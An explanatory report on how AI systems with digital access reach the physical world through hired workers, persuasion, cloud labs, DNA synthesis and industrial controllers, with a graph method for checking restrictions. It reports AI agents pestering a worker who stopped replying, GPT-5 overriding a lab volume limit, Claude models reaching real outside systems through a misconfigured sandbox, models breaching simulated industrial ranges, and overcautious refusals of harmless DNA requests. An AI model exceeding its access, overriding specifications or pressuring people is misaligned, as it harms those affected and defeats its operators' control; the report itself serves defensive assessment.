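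Much of the early activity was publicity. One of the first tasks paid $100 for holding up a sign that said an AI had paid for it, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, which called the site probably a gimmick. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for $20 an hour and then for $5, but no agent contacted him. He applied to put up flyers for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting place while he was in the taxi, and the flyers weren't ready. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he made no money in two days and that every task turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. Becher adds that, according to Rogers, human founders were micromanaging some of the supposedly autonomous agents.

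Some of it was real, though. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Mehta and Deshkumar found an automated system that had posted seven tasks asking workers to call a public library and confirm its opening hours. The workers had to send their answers to an address where software collected them, apparently without anyone reading them. In both of these minor errands, software used people to do something it could not do or to check something it could not check directly.

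Rogers's case also shows how a worker can act as a checkpoint. He accepted $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office, then realised that the delivery was a marketing stunt and stopped replying. Wilkins reports in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* that the agent sent ten follow-up messages within a day, as often as every half hour, and then began writing to his work email. Rogers could refuse because he had found out what the job was for and didn't need the money. Someone who needed the $110 might have answered one of the later messages, which took the agent almost no effort to send.

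Most workers on the site would know less than Rogers did. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 tasks (32.7%) to software connections instead of the website. This does not prove that an AI system wrote them, because a person can use such a connection too. Some automated accounts may also have come in through the website unnoticed. Workers could not tell whether a person or an AI system had posted a task, because the field for the type of poster read "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software.

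The marketplace could also act as a checkpoint. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as one that looks for requests to create accounts in bulk. The rules flagged 52 tasks, only one of them wrongly by their count. In February 2026 the platform appeared to have no such screening. It can restrict access by rule, though. The lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to register from Iran and learned that tasks were unavailable there.

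AI agents can therefore hire people cheaply, at a median payment of $25 per worker. Hiring is unreliable, though, and workers could do most of the 303 tasks from a desk. An operator should assume that any agent with web access and money can try to hire someone, but not that the worker will turn up.

### Persuasion and deception

Agents have also brought people together without paying them. The storytelling event that Yudkowsky and Soares cite came out of the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit project AI Digest gives language models their own computers and a shared goal. In 2025, four models were to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. Twenty-three people came to a park in San Francisco on 18 June. Viewers could send the agents suggestions through a public chat, and a human volunteer ran the event on the day. People came knowing that AI systems had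 organised it, and this was much of the attraction, so the agents did not have to overcome any reluctance.

Persuasion by an AI system had even less to do with the Halloween crowd in Dublin in 2024. People ran the website that published the false listing, and the public found it through ordinary searches.

Controlled experiments measure persuasion more directly. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model that argued for one side, and the researchers compared their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, with that of a control group. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, opinion moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who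 had disagreed at the start. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and in the most persuasive set-up nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

These effects are large for one short conversation, but they are effects on stated opinions. The participants had agreed to take part, their answers had no consequences for them, and the conversations included no requests for physical action. A shift from 40 to 56 on a question about rail fares doesn't show that someone has become more willing to open a locked cabinet for a stranger. The experiment also left out things that a working agent may have, such as weeks of contact, knowledge of the person, and money. It therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a system could persuade people to do.

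The most serious evidence comes from lawsuits over deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of them. The company and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided what had caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death, arguing in its reply that November that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards.

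The chat records can establish that in both cases the system produced text that one person read, and that serious bodily harm followed. The dispute is over whether the person would have died without the conversations, how much weight to give illness and other troubles, and whether the company could have foreseen the outcome. Individual cases also cannot settle whether such conversations contribute to deaths in general. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, some because they are already in distress, so some deaths would follow conversations even if the conversations had no effect.

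In a related English case, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in December 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot on the Replika app had encouraged him. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the sentencing judge accepted that the encouragement had influenced a vulnerable man, but noted that he had formed the intent to kill before the conversations began.

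These cases show a weakness in the table above, which assumes that people will weigh what a system tells them before acting on it. A person in crisis may be unable to do that, so the service itself has to refuse, by ending the conversation or bringing in somebody else.

### Unknowing steps and who is liable

A person can also help an agent without being told anything false. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, making everyone who answered part of a survey they hadn't agreed to join. That survey was harmless, but the JURIST commentary describes a sinister version in which a user tells an agent to find out someone's daily routine. The agent splits the job into small errands for different workers. Each worker reports one ordinary fact, and only the agent and its user see the full routine.

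*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines who would be criminally liable if an agent used hired workers in this way. The English doctrine of innocent agency covers a person who carries out a crime for someone else without knowing the facts that make it a crime. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died, without knowing it was poisoned. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife. To be guilty as an accessory, a helper must at least know the "essential matters" of the offence, although deliberately not asking may count as knowing.

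The doctrine normally passes responsibility up to the planner, but a court cannot convict an AI agent, which has no legal personality. Krook works through five scenarios: an agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction, a user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime, an anonymous user, a group of users, and agents that recruit other agents. For each, he considers the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker, which gives 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in one, for the user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable.

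Krook takes this as evidence of a large responsibility gap, but the tally makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine outcomes without liability belong to the agent, which would not be liable in any scenario. The worker could be liable in all five scenarios, depending on what they knew, so no scenario rules out liability for everyone. The actual gap is limited to cases where the workers knew nothing and the user either intended no crime or cannot be found. It is still serious, because splitting a plan into errands is a good way to keep workers from knowing anything. Krook also writes mainly about English criminal law, and a victim might still sue somebody for negligence, though he expects users to argue that they could not have foreseen what their agent would do.

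Liability matters to a restriction because people who fear it have a reason to ask questions. Krook would make users and workers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for commonly known risks. When an agent asks a person to confirm a decision, Bhatt would keep the agent's developer accountable rather than the person who clicked "yes". He also wants workers to know when an AI system is directing them and to have the right to refuse unsafe tasks. Bhatt has the better case on workers, because strict liability makes people more careful only if they have something to check, and workers on RentAHuman could not even find out whether a person had posted the task.

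Even if workers knew who posted a task, they would not know the plan behind it. Only the marketplace, the payment provider and the agent's operator can see several steps together. The operator is best placed to do so because its logs can record every request the agent sends, across all channels.

### The water utility's emails and work orders

The invented utility's assistant reaches people mainly through internal email and maintenance work orders. Its order to close the wrong valve would appear in the same queue as engineers' orders, and the technician may have several others to finish that day. To judge whether to refuse it, the technician would need to know that the assistant raised it, which readings prompted it and which streets the valve supplies. If the order form has no space for this information, the technician can't effectively check the assistant's orders.

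Email is less predictable than a work order, which has a fixed form and goes to a maintenance crew. An email can ask anyone at the utility for anything. If the assistant emails the control room to ask for pump 3 at 40% power and an operator agrees, the request reaches the operational technology in one step, even though the assistant controls no actuator and the utility has broken no rule. To catch this, the operator would need to know that no engineer had asked for the change. The recipients all work for the utility, which limits the harm if the assistant starts writing to people it has no reason to contact, as agents did in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

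Two requests that are each reasonable can also cause harm together. On Monday the assistant emails a supervisor to suggest taking one main out of service for inspection. On Tuesday it raises a work order to close a valve on the backup main. The supervisor and the crew each see a routine job, but together they cut off the supply to a housing estate. A mistake about which main is the backup is enough to cause this, without any plan or deception. The control room could catch the problem, but only if it receives both the email and the work order before anyone closes a valve.

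## Tracing physical effects through laboratories and industrial equipment

Some digital outputs can lead to physical effects without going through a person who could refuse. An automated laboratory or plant carries out any valid instruction it receives, so an AI system that can send it one can cause physical effects without a robot of its own.

### From a file to a moving machine

The process usually starts with a file or message, such as a list of liquids and volumes, a drawing of a metal part or a new setting for a pump. Software at the receiving end checks that the file is complete and correctly formatted, translates it into commands for particular machines and queues the job. When the machines are free, they carry out the commands, and their sensors send measurements back. Someone may have to load materials or clear a jam, but often nobody decides whether the job should run.

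The physical effect is indirect when the receiving firm's own software issues the machine commands, as when a warehouse robot picks an online order. That software can reject a job, but only if somebody has written a rule for doing so.

In industry, the receiving machine is often a programmable logic controller, a small computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors. An AI system can reach laboratory machines as a customer, because laboratories sell access to them. Industrial sites such as waterworks do not sell access to their controllers, so the system needs a connection that somebody has left open, or a way to break in.

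### GPT-5 in a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory runs automated experiments for customers over the internet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals instead of in living cells. The test protein was harmless and glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield by its brightness. OpenAI announced the results in February 2026.

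Each round followed the same loop:

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments. Each design filled one plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells, and held 78 different recipes in four copies, plus controls.
2. A program checked every design against fixed rules and rejected any that the laboratory could not run.
3. The team selected designs from those that had passed.
4. Custom code turned each selected design into a job for Ginkgo's control software.
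5. Robots dispensed the liquids and moved the plates between instruments, which kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
6. The results went back to GPT-5 as a data file. It analysed them, wrote a notebook entry with its explanations and new hypotheses, and designed the next batch.

The team completed this loop six times in six months, and the last three rounds took only two months. Conditions changed a good deal over that period.

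| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no examples or earlier results to work from |
| 2 | 32 | It had the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began to add ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | It had a computer, the internet and the paper describing the existing record; staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Much the same set-up as round 4 |
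| 6 | 128 | The team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a marking scheme that experts had written |

The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and the yield was 27% higher. OpenAI, in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), attributed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures on 580 plates to the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues counted 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates in the rounds and gave 36,000 as the total for the whole project. Either number is far more than a person would attempt by hand.

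GPT-5 deserves only part of the credit for the saving. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team changed several things at once. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the previous record, told Nature that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. But before it had seen Jewett's paper, GPT-5 had suggested one of the substitutions that made his recipe cheap. The result also covers only one protein in one system. When the team tried one of its good recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level that a standard laboratory test could detect.

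The fact that the loop worked at all matters more for assessing a restriction. GPT-5 sent only data files, but those files determined what robots mixed in more than a hundred thousand wells.

### The format check and the people

The program that checked the designs was in effect an allow-list. It specified the permitted ingredients and volumes, the plate layout and the number of copies of each recipe. Enough designs failed that the team requested twice as many as it needed from GPT-5. Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in two of the 480 plates that the laboratory ran.

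In one of these, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received more liquid than the specification allowed. The team added a rule to prevent a repeat. In the other, a unit conversion error in GPT-5's code caused the robots to dispense only two sugars into every well, and the plate produced no protein.

The plate of sugars shows the limits of this kind of checkpoint. A format check establishes that the robots can carry out a design, but not that the design makes sense, and it can show that the design is harmless only if someone has put rules about harm into it. The Ginkgo project was safe mainly because people had chosen a harmless goal and a short list of ingredients. From the fourth round, GPT-5 could also read the checking program. This was convenient for a cooperative system, but an operator worried about an uncooperative one should not assume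 that it would have to guess the rules.

People did a lot of the work around the loop. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that humans chose the scientific problem, the measure of success and the limits of the experiments. Staff also wrote all the machine protocols, prepared the cell extract, and loaded and unloaded materials. They tested by hand some stock solutions that the robots were dispensing badly, then changed them. The record $422 figure also depended on manual work, because it comes from small tubes, which staff ran themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that the project needed human oversight for improving protocols and handling ingredients.

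Few of these people could have stopped a bad experiment. A technician who loads a tray of chemicals does not review the 78 recipes on each plate, and could not do so at the speed of the robots. The purchase of new ingredients was a better checkpoint. GPT-5 suggested more than 20, and staff had to find a supplier for each one and add it to the permitted list before a robot could use it. They considered each request separately, with a description of what the ingredient was for.

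Ginkgo also limited GPT-5's control by writing the protocols itself, so GPT-5 could fill in recipes but could not tell the machines to do something new. Other laboratories may let AI agents write the protocols. *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests for AI agents in biology, includes a task in which the agent writes code to operate liquid-handling robots. If a robot runs that code unaltered, the agent is commanding an actuator, regardless of how the customer agreement describes the service.

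### RAND's test of DNA design

The owner of a cloud laboratory can close a user's account, but a benchtop synthesiser, which makes short pieces of DNA, can stand in the user's own building. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a report from the American think tank IFP, compares the machine's size to that of a minifridge.

In February 2026, Kyle Brady and colleagues at RAND published a test of whether AI agents could design DNA for such a machine. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the test. Brady's team gave agents built on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a simulated version of a commercial synthesiser's controls. The agents had to design sets of DNA pieces for two targets, the harmless green protein and one segment of an influenza virus. The researchers scored the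 designs against criteria that included expert review.

Three of the newest models in the test, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reliably met every criterion. Models released before GPT-5 kept making one small mistake that would have spoiled the result in the laboratory, although a few lines of code would have fixed it. Still, all eight models tested produced biologically coherent DNA segments in at least some attempts, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), a summary of RAND's report.

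The researchers also tested one design outside the simulation. An agent using o3, one of the older models, had designed DNA for the green protein and written a laboratory protocol. People made the DNA and put it into bacteria, and the colonies glowed green under ultraviolet light. The protocol needed only minor changes.

Four of the models (Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) refused every request that involved influenza. o3 and Claude Opus 4 also refused about half of the requests for the harmless protein. Brady and colleagues warned against treating the refusals as effective protection, because they had not seriously tried to get round them. The test covered only one way of assembling DNA, with some of the materials chosen in advance, and did not measure what a person and an agent could do together.

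So the agents could do the design work, but the test provides little evidence about whether they could get a physical result without skilled people. The same limit applies to a related RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which found that seven agents could begin to use specialised biological software, another digital step.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the best evidence about the physical step, a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Some had help from language models and others had only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Good advice evidently didn't make up for the novices' inexperience with laboratory work. However,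 the models tested are now more than a year old, and the result is less reassuring about automated laboratories, where robots supply much of the manual skill that the novices lacked.

### Order screening

Most users of synthetic DNA still buy it from a company, which can screen the order before making it. The company compares the requested sequence with known hazardous ones and checks who the customer is. Unlike Ginkgo's format check, this screening requires the company to judge whether the order could cause harm. It works the same way whether a person or an AI system designed the sequence, so the company doesn't need to know what software the customer used.

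Screening coverage among DNA providers is poor. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a world map of more than 700 providers, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the rest may screen without announcing it. Many of the providers without a legal duty to screen are in low- and middle-income countries, often because governments there have not yet addressed the issue. Zakaria and colleagues recommend treating screening as one imperfect safeguard among several.

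The United States has no general legal requirement to screen gene synthesis orders either. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI in January 2026, states that American sellers did not have to screen their orders. A 2024 federal framework covers purchases made with federal research money. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a gap for all other buyers, and an executive order has told officials to plan how to close it.

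Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar want to close this gap by law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write regulations. According to PolicyRisk's summary, also titled *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, sellers would have to screen both orders and customers and undergo surprise tests, and could lose their certification if they did not comply. PolicyRisk lists the bill as introduced. On 3 June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for such a law in a letter reported in HEAL Security's *Open Letter*, but as of late 2026 there is no sign that Congress has passed one.

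An operator should therefore count screening as a checkpoint only if it knows that the supplier screens orders. Screening by DNA companies also misses DNA made on a benchtop synthesiser, because the machine's owner doesn't order the finished DNA. In that case, the checkpoint has to be in the machine or at its sale. The Senate bill would cover companies that sell the equipment as well as those that sell DNA.

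### An industrial network in simulation

An AI system can pay a laboratory for its services without deceiving it, but has to break into a plant's systems if it has no authorised connection to them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has used a simulated network called Cooling Tower to measure how far models can get. In it, an agent attempts a seven-step attack on industrial controls and has to get past ordinary office-type computers, which make up part of the network.

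Models did badly at first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's strongest model at the time failed to complete the range. The model got stuck in the office part, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed that spring, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had yet succeeded.

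AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a later version of the same Anthropic model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had cited the April failure as evidence that a restricted system could not reach industrial controls had to withdraw the claim within weeks, even though no new model had been released.

The range is easier to attack than a real plant. The agent starts with access to a small network that has no defenders and lacks the usual defensive software, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. AISI also tells the agent to attack. Three successes in ten under those conditions show that a model can complete the whole chain. They don't show how likely it is to succeed against a waterworks with a competent security team, or that an AI office assistant would attempt an attack unprompted.

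### Newer tests

AISI has since made the office part harder. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted route through it. In results published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

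Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers but still no human defenders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, one important security feature did not work in the simulation, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range also contains no industrial equipment, so its results can't simply be combined with Cooling Tower's. But an intruder often has to get through an office network to reach a plant's controls, and the model that failed in April had failed at that kind of barrier.

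*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios that the consultancy Booz Allen ran with physical industrial equipment in its isolated laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes, and they moved equipment within minutes. A laboratory built for the test may be easier to attack than a working plant, but the result undercuts the assumption that a general-purpose model couldn't operate unfamiliar industrial systems.

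A third set of tests involved only planning. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also classed as advanced succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best American model with freely downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%, and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Nobody else can repeat the comparison because Frenos did not name the models, and the tests did not measure whether a model could carry out its plan and disrupt physical equipment.

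Independent results should become easier to get. In July the US Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a test environment for AI agents in power systems and other operational technology.

Sabin also points out that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected network traffic, so a failed attack may still disrupt a plant. By the same reasoning, an assistant could cause a physical effect without attacking anything, for example by searching the wrong part of a network for a missing file.

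### The August 2026 advisory

People are already using AI-written programs against industrial controllers. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The attackers were using AI to write scripts, which they disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The advisory names water and wastewater among other sectors, according to *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water industry's security body.

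The agencies attributed the campaign to unidentified people who chose the targets, directed the work and used AI to speed up part of it. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling this "an evolution in threat actor capabilities" because it greatly reduces the skill and time that such scripts require. The agencies thought the attackers were probably exploring the systems and preparing to disrupt them later. The advisory is therefore evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show that an AI-written script damaged a plant.

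About two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers. Greig does not link those intrusions to AI, and the agencies did not attribute the August campaign to anyone.

A model with no tools and no network access can write such a script, give it to its user and still comply with even the strictest version of a digital-only restriction. The checkpoints on this route are the provider's refusal to write the script and the protection around the controller.

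Attackers may soon no longer need a provider's cooperation. In July AISI reported that models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without a provider's supervision, were behind the leading models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. The comparison covered abilities only up to February 2026, so it does not show how soon such models will match the later results on Cooling Tower.

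The agencies advised plant owners to isolate the controllers from the internet, install updates and monitor for intruders, all of which are ordinary security measures. Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* adds that no single update solves the problem and recommends separating the control network from the office network.

### Comparing the two routes

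| | Laboratories | Industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | The laboratory, the DNA seller or whoever controls the customer's account and money | The plant's owner, through the design of the network, and control-room staff if they notice in time |
| How fast it runs | About a day for one batch and weeks for a round in the GPT-5 project | 16 minutes from the edge of the network to the controls in Booz Allen's laboratory; 15 hours to take over a hardened office network in AISI's |
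| How an operator closes it | Give the system no laboratory account and no means of paying for one | Remove every path from the system to the control network |
| What can reopen it | A colleague who places the order, or a synthesiser on the premises | A supplier's remote connection, or a new link between the networks |

The laboratory route is easier for an operator to close for its own system. A laboratory normally needs an account, a payment and someone to supply materials, so at least one other party has to cooperate before any work starts. If the operator forgets to set up the account, the route stays closed. The work is also slow enough for a person to check the invoice before the next round begins. Closing the route for every AI system in the world is harder, because hundreds of companies in many countries sell DNA and no common rule covers them.

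On the industrial side, forgetting something has the opposite effect, because one overlooked connection may be enough for an AI system to reach the equipment, and nobody has to approve its use. The system can also act faster than people react, especially at night. The plant's owner controls both ends of the connection and can unplug it without waiting for Congress to act or for a supplier to improve its practices, but it is hard to know whether any other connection remains. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that most owners of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure because an outside supplier created it. Proctor's company sells help with this problem, but the agencies' advisory makes the same point.

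### The water utility's networks

The invented utility's assistant reads a copy of the sensor readings. Those readings come from operational technology on the control network, so a link must connect that network to the office network, where the assistant runs. If the equipment on that link can carry data only out of the control network, the assistant cannot send anything back through it. If the link is an ordinary two-way connection with a read-only password, the protection depends on somebody having set the permissions correctly and on the assistant being unable to bypass them.

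The web browser needs checking too. The utility gave it to the assistant to look things up on public websites, but a browser on the office network can also open internal pages. If one of those pages is a pump's control panel, the assistant can reach an actuator through the browser, and the table of eight tools is incomplete because it lists only outside websites as the browser's recipients. The assistant might find the page by accident while looking for a pump manual.

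The utility has no account with a cloud laboratory, so the assistant cannot start an experiment as a customer, but it can order spare parts up to £500. Suppose one supplier cuts seals to order, and its website sends each uploaded drawing straight to a cutting machine. If the assistant gets a dimension wrong, the machine cuts the seal to that dimension and the supplier delivers it. Nobody looks at the drawing until a crew tries to fit the seal, and the crew may not notice a small error.

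The utility could easily close that route by limiting the ordering tool to catalogue parts from named suppliers. An engineer will need longer to find every link between its offices and its pumps, and the network plan probably predates the pump supplier's maintenance connection.

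## Working out what is guaranteed with tools and network access

Each example so far has shown one route to physical effects: a colleague who trusts an email, a website that passes drawings to a cutting machine, a forgotten page that controls a pump. Anyone who has to vouch for a restriction needs to look for all the routes together, and the simplest way is to draw a graph.

### Drawing the graph

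A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here the points are the AI system, its tools, and every person, service and machine that might respond to them, down to the individual valves and pumps. An arrow runs from one point to another if something that happens at the start of the arrow can change what happens at its end. An operator can draw the graph in five steps:

1. Write down the system and each of its tools.
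2. For each tool, ask who or what receives its output, and draw an arrow to every recipient.
3. Do the same for each recipient, and carry on until no new points appear.
4. Mark the points at which something physical happens.
5. Mark every arrow that has a checkpoint on it.

R(s) is the set of everything that can be reached from the system s by following the graph's arrows. The graph supports the claim "s cannot bring about the physical effect p" only if p is not in R(s).

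It helps to search the graph again without the arrows that have checkpoints. If p can still be reached, there is a route on which nobody can refuse. Otherwise, every route to p has at least one checkpoint, and the protection depends on how well those checkpoints work.

It is often quicker to search backwards from the pump than forwards from the AI system. This means finding what can command the pump, then what can command that, and so on, to see whether the chain leads back to the AI system. A forward search can become unmanageable in an office, where anyone may phone anyone. Both searches find the same routes, but far fewer things can command a pump directly than can receive messages from a busy mailbox.

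The graph shows what is possible, but not how likely it is. It errs on the side of caution as long as people draw an arrow whenever they are unsure, so the dangerous mistake is to leave out an arrow that belongs there. A graph of 30 points has 870 possible arrows, and although most are plainly absent, someone has to judge the rest correctly.

A single route is easy to break because removing any one of its arrows is enough. But if three routes lead to a valve and the operator blocks only two, the system can still get the valve closed.

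For the same reason, one added connection can undo the guarantee. Suppose a new arrow runs from u, which the system can already reach, to v. What the system can reach then becomes

R(s) ∪ R(v)

so it gains v and everything beyond v. The change may happen a long way from the system. Imagine that the invented water utility tires of sending crews out to turn valves, and lets its work-order software send routine valve movements straight to the control network. The assistant has the same eight tools as the day before, but its work orders can now close a valve at three in the morning without anyone reading them.

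New connections are also becoming easier to make. Zhu and Cai distinguish "action coverage", which grows when a system gets more tools or devices, from "assurance", which grows when authorisation, checking and recovery improve. In the systems they reviewed, they often found gains in coverage better documented than gains in assurance. They argue that common protocols let tools and agents work together but do not establish that it is safe to delegate work to them. If a laboratory installs a driver layer such as Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard on a computer that an agent already uses, that one installation may connect the agent to every instrument attached to the computer.

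An operator therefore has to redraw the graph when anything within the system's reach changes, not only when the system itself does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD's ACSC (the Australian government's cyber security centre) and partner agencies in four other countries, describes an invented firm that reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. The agent has broad access to the firm's finances, email and contracts, and over time other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and so can alter contracts and approve payments.

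### The water utility's graph

Three of the assistant's eight tools (the document reader, the sensor data and the offline code) send nothing to other people or their machines, provided that the sensor link carries data in one direction only and the code cannot escape its sandbox. These tools matter mainly as inputs, because anyone who can put a document where the assistant will read it may influence what it does next. The other five tools do not move anything either, but each leads to physical effects through other people or their machines.

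| Tool | A physical effect within its reach | Gained by removing it | Lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports | An engineer reads a wrong finding and has the wrong main dug up | Little, while the same finding can go by email | The main thing that the assistant is for |
| Internal email | The control room changes a pump's speed on request | The least predictable routes inside the utility close | Quick questions, and warnings about a possible leak |
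| Work orders | A crew closes the wrong valve | A person has to write each order and may notice a mistake | Staff time spent on typing |
| Spare parts | A supplier makes a seal to the wrong size and a crew fits it | No outside firm makes or ships anything at the assistant's request | A buyer has to place the small orders |
| Web browser | A stranger does a job for the assistant, or an internal page changes a pump's settings | Routes to strangers and to forgotten control pages close | Manuals, prices and weather forecasts |

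Removing a tool stops the assistant from causing an effect with that tool, but it may still be able to cause the same effect with another. The assistant can get the wrong valve closed by raising a work order, emailing the crew's supervisor, or writing a report that persuades an engineer to raise the order. It can also use the browser to submit the customer leak-report form on the utility's public website, which brings out a crew. To rule out this one effect, the utility would have to remove all four tools.

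If the utility removed all five, nothing the assistant did could have a physical effect, but nobody could read its answers either. An assistant is useful only if somebody sees its output, and that person is the start of a route. The utility therefore cannot promise that its assistant will have no physical effects. It can aim for a weaker but still worthwhile promise that every route to a valve or a pump includes a person who can refuse.

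The browser is the best tool to remove first because it reaches the most people and machines, and staff could save the manuals in the document store instead. Removing work orders while keeping email would probably make matters worse, because the assistant would then send its requests as free text that anyone might act on, rather than through a form that leaves a record.

### Levels of access

An operator can also compare broader levels of access, each of which includes the ones above it in the table.

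| Level | What it still rules out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Any effect that no reader brings about | People read the text, and no program acts on it |
| Offline code | Any contact between the running code and the outside world | The sandbox holds and has no network connection |
| Fixed tools | Anything that the listed calls cannot produce in any combination | The list is current, and each service does only what the operator thinks it does |
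| Downloads from an approved source | Direct contact with any other internet address | The server that passes on the requests has no exploitable flaw |
| Email and payments | Messages to people off the permitted list, and spending above the limit | Recipients do not pass on bad requests, and the mail and payment services enforce the limits |
| Open internet | Only what nobody and nothing online will do for the system | Other people's defences hold |

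Text only is the strongest of these levels, but an operator can lose it without noticing. If an engineer writes a short script that copies the model's suggested setting into a controller, the model still produces only text, but the machine acts on that text without anyone reading it first.

Operators need to check that code meant to run offline has no network connection. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the prompts told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic did not know which of its tests had a connection. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have got online, then found the fourth incident in a further set that also had internet access. The company believes that none of this would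 have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An operator should therefore try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before calling it offline. Whether a sandbox can be proved to isolate a program is a separate question about enforcement.

Fixed tools rule out less than their names suggest. For example, the utility's work-order form has a notes box that can hold a request for almost anything. ASD's ACSC warns that an incomplete or old allow-list may give an agent access to commands beyond its intended permissions, and that an attacker can use an outdated approval if software checks permission only at start-up.

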